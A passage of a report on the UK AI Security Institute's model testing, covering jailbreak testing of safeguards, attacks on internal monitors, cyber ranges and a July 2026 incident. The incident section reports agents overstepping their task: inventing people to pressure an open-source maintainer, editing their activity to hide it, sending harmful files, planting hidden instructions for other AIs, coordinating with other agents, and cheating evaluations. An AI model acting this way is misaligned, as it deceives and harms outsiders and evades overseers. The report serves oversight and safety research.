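The next step is elicitation. In the joint tests, staff first ran the model on practice tasks and read its attempts to find problems unrelated to its ability, such as a tool that kept timing out. They fixed these before running the real tests. UK AISI keeps the practice tasks separate from the real ones because tuning an agent on the tasks that determine its score would inflate the result. With o1, problems remained after the first full run, so the institutes went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

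In some tests, when a model failed a hacking task, British testers gave it hints or corrected one of its steps to see whether it could finish the rest. A model that fails alone but succeeds after one hint could still be very useful to a criminal who knows a little about hacking, and an automated score of zero would not show this.

How far the testers go depends on what they find. In 2024, UK AISI was trying out three levels of testing, which it described as an ideal that it had not fully reached:

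- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff tailor their elicitation to the model, devise new attacks and look closely at individual successes and failures.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. They involve experts in the relevant field and sometimes studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than without it.

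A worrying result at one level of testing triggers the next. But a light test might miss a danger, and then nobody would run the deeper tests that could have found it. UK AISI acknowledged this risk and called it an open scientific question. The most capable models also need the longest tests, yet companies may be in the greatest hurry to release them. The institute was considering doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but nobody had established how similar the two models needed to be.

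The institute reports privately to the company, which alone decides what to fix and when to release. The institute doesn't publish everything it finds. UK AISI withheld its biology results on both Sonnet and o1 from publication, while the US institute published its own results on the same models. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently didn't stop the US institute from publishing, which suggests that withholding the British results was UK AISI's choice.

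### Finding and fixing weak safeguards

A laboratory can't easily act on a finding that its model is good at chemistry, because the same ability makes the model useful to legitimate chemists. A weak safeguard is easier to fix, because the laboratory can often change a filter without training a new model, and the testers can then check whether their attack still works. If the institutes have changed any products, we would therefore expect to see the changes in safeguards.

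The Sonnet test included an early version of this work. The US institute combined malicious requests from a public collection with publicly available jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The model complied with most of the requests. UK AISI used public requests and a private set about criminal activity, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

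The British testers measured how often the model complied on a single attempt and how often it did so at least once in several attempts. These rates can be very different, so a safeguard that stops most attempts may do little against someone who keeps trying. If an attack works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will work at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time.

UK AISI also checked whether its attacks made the model less capable by applying them to harmless graduate-level science questions and looking for a drop in the score. A confusing prompt might get past the safeguards but leave the model unable to give useful help, so a tester who counted only refusals would overestimate the danger.

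One of the attacks, a prompt that UK AISI had developed against the previous Sonnet, worked well on the new model without alteration. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which it said was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the model, but the institutes did not report that it changed anything as a result. The test is therefore better evidence that the institutes could find weaknesses than that their findings led to fixes.

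The institute's work on safeguards became more systematic in 2025. In February it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in May it published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The principles complement the safety case, because a company arguing that its safeguards are good enough needs evidence about how they hold up under attack. In September, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, looked at how far the software industry's methods for reporting security flaws could work for AI safeguards.

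In the same year, UK AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards from end to end. Beaumont writes that the tests revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. He says the institute's work with developers led to "concrete mitigations", and both companies described fixes that followed from the tests. These accounts are the clearest evidence that a government institute has changed a frontier product.

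Outsiders can't easily check how serious the flaws were, or whether the company's own staff would soon have found them. The institute and the companies also all benefit from reports that testers found flaws and developers promptly fixed them. But the companies didn't have to give the testers access, and they had little reason to keep working with them if the findings were trivial. UK AISI called the collaborations voluntary and ongoing that September, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI thought they were useful.

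The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, shows that the time testers needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations. A bypass that once took ten minutes, for example, would then take nearly seven hours. That could deter someone who is merely curious, but an organised group can spare the time.

The figure may even understate the improvement, because the institute's red team had presumably become more skilled in the meantime. But the laboratories were working on their safeguards anyway, and a comparison between two generations of a model can't separate their own efforts from the effect of the institute's reports. That would require comparing safeguards that the institute tested with similar ones that it didn't.

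In February 2026, UK AISI presented an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could make the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak a less meaningful measure, because a program can do the searching. It also gives the laboratories a harder test to prepare for.

The institute has also started to test for more than dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards. In November 2025 it reported that it had tested models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, for misalignment, which means acting against users' intentions. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to test them. The public never sees these monitors, so this work requires much more trust from a laboratory than testing a chatbot does.

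### Secrecy, late access and the lack of a veto

The most common complaint about these tests is that outsiders rarely learn what happened. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. By then the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, including Google's Gemini Ultra. The public learned of the Gemini Ultra test only because people with knowledge of it spoke to the magazine. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

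Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing detailed results and methods could help companies manipulate the tests, as the British technology trade association techUK (2024) explains. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to refuse only those requests. Instructions for a working jailbreak shouldn't be public either.

This is a much better reason to hide the questions than to hide the scores. In the joint tests, UK AISI kept 32 of its 47 hacking tasks private and still published how many the models solved. At other times, the institute has published results without naming the models. Readers can then follow the overall trend, but they can't ask a particular company why its safeguards failed or choose a safer product. The most likely explanation is that companies are more willing to open their models to testers who won't embarrass them. If so, the institute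 gets more access but puts less public pressure on the companies. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the companies fix in private.

Access can also come late. In 2025, UK parliamentarians complained that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had been the only laboratory to give the institute a model before release, so a company's good record doesn't guarantee access to its next model. The 2023 promises did not specify how early companies had to give access, so critics had little to hold Google to. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

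Critics also argue that voluntary testing favours the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that many of the evaluators its researchers spoke to thought current practices served companies' interests better than those of regulators or the public. It adds that testers who don't know what is in a model's training data will find it very hard to tell whether the model has unexpected abilities. UK AISI would probably agree in part, since it has asked for deeper access than a chat window provides. Irving told TIME that the institute wants to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, and that this is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

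UK AISI's own view of the science counts against giving institutes the power to block releases, which would be the obvious remedy. It wrote in 2024 that evaluations were too immature to certify that a system is safe, and Irving said that they couldn't confidently rule out every risk. An institute that can't say when a model is safe would struggle to justify keeping one off the market for months.

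A power to delay would be easier to defend. To ask for another two weeks, the institute would only need to show that it hadn't finished testing, or that the company hadn't fixed a serious flaw. The companies would object that a delay costs money and helps their competitors, and in 2024 people close to them were already complaining about the institute's speed. Applying the same rule to every laboratory would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, at least among companies that want to sell in Britain. But a company could release its model elsewhere first, and a British delay wouldn't protect people in those countries.

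### Advice to developers and evaluators inside the companies

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. UK AISI says the publication gives its view of the new challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will work with industry to develop those practices. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

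The institute's 2024 post on testing mostly covered how outside evaluators should design and run their tests. The new guidance covers what laboratories should do themselves, including during training, which an institute that tests finished models does not observe. No company has to follow it. If it has any influence, the practices should appear in later system cards, ideally including those of companies that didn't help write it.

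In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could solve the problem of late access, because embedded evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a finished model and a testing window. But the pledges don't guarantee a place for UK AISI or the US center, because a nonprofit such as METR would also qualify as a third party. An institute that did get a place would see far more than it does now, but the company would still decide whether to let it in.

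## The UK cyber tests and the incident of July 2026

UK AISI measures the hacking ability of frontier models by giving them a suite of separate tasks, each rated by how long it would take a human expert, and using the scores to estimate a trend. It also tests whether models can complete an attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an attacker has to work through step by step. In July 2026, agents on one of these ranges targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's cyber work therefore affects its authority through both the results it produces and its record of running dangerous tests safely.

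### Measuring ability in human hours

The suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by attacking a website or learning how a program works without seeing its source code.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute turns the scores into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. The institute then looks at how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the length at which it is 80%. The time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

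METR developed this method for software work. It fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. Suppose the factor is two, and a model succeeds half the time on 64-minute tasks. Its odds of success are then 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 16 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore 64 minutes at the 50% threshold and 16 minutes at the 80% threshold. The horizon's growth rate depends much less on the threshold, provided the curve keeps its shape. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds.

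UK AISI adopted METR's practice of measuring tasks by how long they take people, its reliability thresholds and its method of fitting an exponential curve to the best models of each period. It added a suite consisting only of hacking tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The limit makes scores comparable over time but understates what a model could do with more tokens.

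By February 2026, the institute's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The institute said it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

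Two checks support the February figure. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. METR uses its own tasks and its own timings of human experts, so a quirk of the British test suite probably doesn't explain the short doubling time.

The results for the newest models are much less certain because these models fail almost none of the tasks in the suite. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the token limit. If a model hardly ever fails, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate starts to drop. The institute says it couldn't calculate horizons for these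 models at all without the token limit.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens probably also hides some of the growth in capability, because recent models gain the most from a larger budget. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. An attacker with money to spend won't stop at the limit, so the institute's figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal could do with one.

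### The Last Ones

A model might solve many separate tasks and still be unable to combine them into an attack. The Last Ones tests this with a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the company's network, which nobody defends. Models can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the task suite, and UK AISI thinks they would probably do even better with more.

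Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, finishing 3 of its 10 runs, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the model, which finished 6 of 10 runs. It also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before. In May, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, though Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10.

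With only ten runs, these rates are very uncertain. The usual formula for a standard error works badly here, since it would give a model that succeeds ten times out of ten no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap a good deal, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at this cyber range. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. These runs alone are not enough to conclude that Anthropic doubled the model's ability between checkpoints.

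The runs are much better evidence that a model can complete the attack at all, because a single success proves it. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, since a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 28%, which would be enough for an attacker who can try again.

The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than a count of complete runs, but it can understate what a model can do. The steps build on one another, so a model that can't get past one obstacle gets no credit for later steps it might have managed. Opus 4.6's average of 16 may depend as much on where the hard steps are as on how much of the attack the model could do.

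### The incident of 25 to 28 July

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Its *Incident Report* says staff tested seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. Staff also gave the agents access to the open internet so the agents could download tools as a real attacker would. The institute says such choices had been common practice in frontier evaluations.

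On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live.

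A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

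The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being careful.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often either model would take such actions, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents continued work that others had started.

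None of the agents broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. But the isolation couldn't protect outsiders, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

The institute's own mistakes also contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. That error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had what they needed. The institute had not told the agents to stay away from real targets or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

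UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved, even though it had been publishing estimates that their hacking ability was doubling every few months. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, the institute had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff therefore had good reason to expect agents to look for unintended routes, but it was harder to foresee that they would invent people and lobby a stranger. The institute says it had never seen a model target real people in this way.

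### The pause and the new controls

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and published its findings in early August, about a week after the alert. It notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. Eastern Eye reports that the institute also suspended further testing of Mythos and informed Britain's data protection regulator. The institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

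On 1 October, about two months after the incident, the institute announced that it could resume most evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it had made the three changes it had promised in August, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that more work remained:

- Tighter network controls limit what an agent can reach. Under the August plan, staff must justify any internet access, which had been the default in cyber tests.
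- Monitoring covers each evaluation while it runs. The plan was for a system that could flag or block an action outside the permitted scope, instead of leaving staff to discover it from the network traffic later.
- Staff design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. They also planned extra checks that the model can solve each task by the intended route.

The institute continued some of its cyber work in the meantime. It based a new test on the conduct it had seen in July and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. The agents worked entirely inside a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.5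 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%. As in July, the attacks included fake identities and malicious code, and they fell outside the scope of the task.

The task suite and the ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack, while this new test measures whether it will attack targets that nobody authorised. The rates still depend partly on skill, because a model that is willing to attack but not skilled enough to finish counts as a zero. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra may therefore come from better hacking.

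The test's instructions also matter. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. One could argue that the test encouraged attacks, since "use your best judgement" is a poor answer to a request for permission to commit a crime. UK AISI partly addressed this objection by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

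UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. The institute couldn't settle the matter from the July transcripts because it couldn't be sure when those agents understood that their targets were real. Results also vary with the setting. In a different simulation, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks compared with Sol's 73.

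### Zero Energy

In November 2026, with most evaluations running again, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building the range with the American security firm SpecterOps and planted no weaknesses in it. The agents had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without any hints. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

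GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, so the two Astra models are far more dependable here than Mythos Preview was on The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

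The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automated defences but no security team, one Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

The institute had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer systems, although they still had no passwords. Zero Energy therefore tested an attacker who is already partly inside. This was another configuration error, a few months after the institute had promised to check its tests more carefully, and the institute's own review had missed it.

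The network error did no damage outside the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as saying they ran every evaluation with the internet off. They also monitored the models separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. With these new controls, the error only made the result harder to interpret, whereas in July a mistake in a prompt had helped push agents towards real targets.

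### Who relies on the results

If laboratories treated these tests as a norm, they would report the scores in their system cards even when the scores were unflattering. There is little evidence that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic list flaws that UK AISI found, but this doesn't show that they think every card should include a time horizon or a score on The Last Ones.

The Astra test comes closer. UK AISI published its account on 28 September, but Socket had already discussed the test early that month, so the result must have come out another way first, most likely in the documents that OpenAI published with the model. If so, OpenAI reported a government test in which its new flagship did considerably worse than its predecessor. That is encouraging, but such reporting would become an expectation only if several laboratories did it release after release.

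OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of risk, when UK AISI published the Zero Energy results. The institute said the models' behaviour on the range supported this assessment. This was a useful check on the company's claim, but OpenAI had set the threshold itself.

Other parts of government rely on the tests more visibly. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the newest models could, and perhaps were likely to, break into some British organisations on their own. He expected open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. He cautioned that the test didn't show that AI could reliably defeat any hardened network or evade a good security team.

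The US body CAISI joined UK AISI in July 2026 to assess the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. So UK AISI's cyber measurements seem to have the most influence on other public bodies. UK AISI usually needs a laboratory's approval to obtain a score, but the NCSC can act on the score without it.

No single range is likely to become a lasting standard. The Last Ones went from unsolved to a 60% success rate within weeks, and Zero Energy was solved at the first attempt. A laboratory that adopted one of them for its system cards would soon report perfect scores. Grading tasks by how long they take a human could last longer, as long as testers keep adding harder tasks, but that part of the method came from METR.

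### The institute's standing after July

Some outsiders saw the incident mainly as a failure of the institute. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a post on 5 August that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". He began the comment with "It happened again", because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar incidents. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, wrote that the institute's report underscored "the lax state of safeguards" around agent testing. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* wrote that recent tests had exposed gaps in monitoring and containment.

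Less direct criticism also came from within the British government. The NCSC reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the recent incidents by saying that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". He did not single out UK AISI, but the institute had found its own problem after the fact.

The institute published a 35-page technical report that describes its own part in what went wrong, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. A few commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' models were, according to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, but this evidence doesn't fit that explanation very well.

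Anthropic, whose model had done most of the damage to the institute's reputation, gave the most favourable judgment. It thanked UK AISI for its "leadership on this incident", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI said the incidents showed that it was important to work with outside evaluators on better standards for testing environments. Both companies had reason to be gracious, since they had had similar failures and had little to gain from arguing over whether the model or the tester was more to blame. Eastern Eye, which had less at stake, treated the incident as proof of the institute's worth because it had uncovered behaviour that the developers had not anticipated.

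The laboratories' actions after the incident are better evidence of whether they still trusted the institute than their statements. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both times with the cyber safeguards off. It would probably not have done this if it thought UK AISI careless. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was also testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, but it said that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the wider withholding that month to a request from the White House. Nothing suggests that the July incident was the reason. On balance, the incident seems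 to have somewhat damaged the institute's reputation for being careful, but not to have reduced its access much.

It is harder to say whether UK AISI's disclosure changed what people expect of other testers. On 31 August, less than four weeks after UK AISI published its report, Anthropic announced new rules for outside organisations that test its models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that these organisations must use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and confirm whether a task is impossible. Before a test, they must also have the model look for flaws in the environment under close human supervision.

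Much of this matches what the institute had just promised to do itself. But Anthropic would probably have tightened its rules without the British report, because its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests in an outside firm's environment. UK AISI may have helped to settle what the rules should contain by explaining publicly how open internet access, late detection and a faulty prompt had combined. Several organisations reached the same expectation at once, each after a failure of its own, so the institute can't take sole credit for it.

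Anthropic can enforce its rules by refusing to share a model, while UK AISI can only recommend its rules to other testers. Anthropic's rules also prohibit internet access, whereas UK AISI's August plan allows it where staff can justify it, because some tests are less realistic without it. If Anthropic applies the same rules to government testers, UK AISI will have to test Anthropic's models without internet access.

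## Hiring from the laboratories

Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took several of UK AISI's senior technical posts within months of its founding. They have seen from the inside how laboratories train and test models, so if an institute's authority comes from its expert staff, they should account for much of it. In the United States, however, a director of CAISI reportedly lost his job because of the same kind of experience.

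### Who built the British team

Jade Leung, OpenAI's governance lead, left for the institute in October 2023. She later also became the prime minister's AI adviser and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

Geoffrey Irving had more direct experience of research on models. He says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In December 2023 he agreed to join the institute as a research director. He started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave for family reasons, start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay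 Area and continue to advise the institute.

The AI Security Institute currently lists two research directors among its leaders. Pawan Mudigonda was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms. Christopher Summerfield leads the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford.

Other important figures came from outside the laboratories. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director until 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, was a technology investor and government adviser. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard, according to the New York Times.

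The institute advertises "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, but it doesn't say how many of its staff came from each. Some of its leaders clearly came from the laboratories, but former laboratory employees may be only a small part of the team.

### Faster hiring, lower pay

The British civil service must normally fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. The people the institute wanted were used to employers where new hires start about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it.

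The institute approached the Commission in 2024. Its parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission responded with a pilot of what it calls class approvals. The department describes a type of job and the conditions for filling it, the Commission approves the class, and the department can then appoint people without seeking approval for each one. Candidates still have several technical and behavioural interviews, and the department reports the appointments afterwards. The Commission expanded the pilot once it was satisfied with the institute's reporting, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

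The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people the institute appointed in this way, including its heads of testing and alignment, its chief information security officer and several engineers. All 15 appointments are temporary and last 24 months. The list leaves out less senior appointments and doesn't give anyone's previous employer, so it doesn't show how many came from a laboratory.

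The AI Security Institute can hire almost as fast as a company, but it can't pay nearly as much. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance adds £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary alone, about £21,600 a year, into a pension.

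The institute's top technical salary, about $195,000, is good pay for a civil servant. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, describes a senior management post that pays only £18,000 more. But the New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's top technical salary.

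The institute doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now has more than 100, so at least about two-thirds of them must have arrived since then. If everyone had a 24-month appointment and nobody stayed on, the institute would have to replace about half its staff each year. The real rate is probably much lower, because some people will renew their terms or win permanent posts, but the institute can't count on keeping the experts it hires.

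It is also hard to credit the staff alone for the institute's success, because the institute could recruit them on these terms only with the Commission's exemption from the ordinary rules. Irving writes that the institute's results earned it further freedom within government, so freedom and results seem to have reinforced each other.

### Christiano and the first US institute

The US institute also hired from the laboratories. In March 2024, before Paul Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over it. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers.

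The critics objected mainly to his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the long-term future. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also claimed that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had chosen him herself.

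It is hard to tell how widespread this opposition was. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge" of the situation, and didn't say how many people had threatened to leave.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as President Biden's executive order had asked the institute to do. But Kaushik understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They were used to carefully measuring things that already existed, and the institute would have to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He thought it would be a shame if an appointment drove away the agency's best scientists.

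Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official announcement, which defended the new leadership team as "the best in their fields". Christiano stayed despite the controversy, and Transformer still counted him among the center's technical talent in July 2026.

Christiano's critics worried that he cared too much about a future catastrophe, and the dispute had little to do with whether he was too close to OpenAI. A company that wanted light testing would have been unlikely to choose someone with that concern. But the critics had a reasonable point about measurement, because someone can know a great deal about training models and still need a metrologist's help to design a test that gives repeatable results.

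### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, reports that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for the company.

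The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War, had announced that organisations doing business with the US military could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that no other AI company, including those in China, had faced equivalent sanctions. Anthropic challenged the government's action in court.

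The Commerce Department described Burns's departure more gently. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

These accounts are more consistent than they first seem, since a director in his first week could easily still be in onboarding. They differ mainly on who made the decision and why. The department gave no reason that would explain such a sudden reversal, while the reason in the press accounts fits the timing. Several other outlets also mention the Anthropic connection, including Straight Arrow News in *Third AI leader out in a year* and NDTV in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, but they seem to draw on the same few reports. The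 press explanation is likely, but the administration hasn't confirmed it.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term and had also worked at the Office of Naval Research. Fall had long experience running government science but, as far as his published career shows, had never worked at a frontier AI company. He resigned in July after about three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

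Conflict of interest is a reasonable argument against appointing a recent Anthropic employee as director of CAISI, who oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. Even a scrupulous person might find it hard to treat a former employer like any other company. Governments ordinarily handle this with steps such as making an official sell shares or stay out of particular decisions, but none of the accounts mentions an attempt to take any such step. They also don't suggest that Burns's time at OpenAI was a problem, so the objection was probably to Anthropic in particular, which had fallen out with the government.

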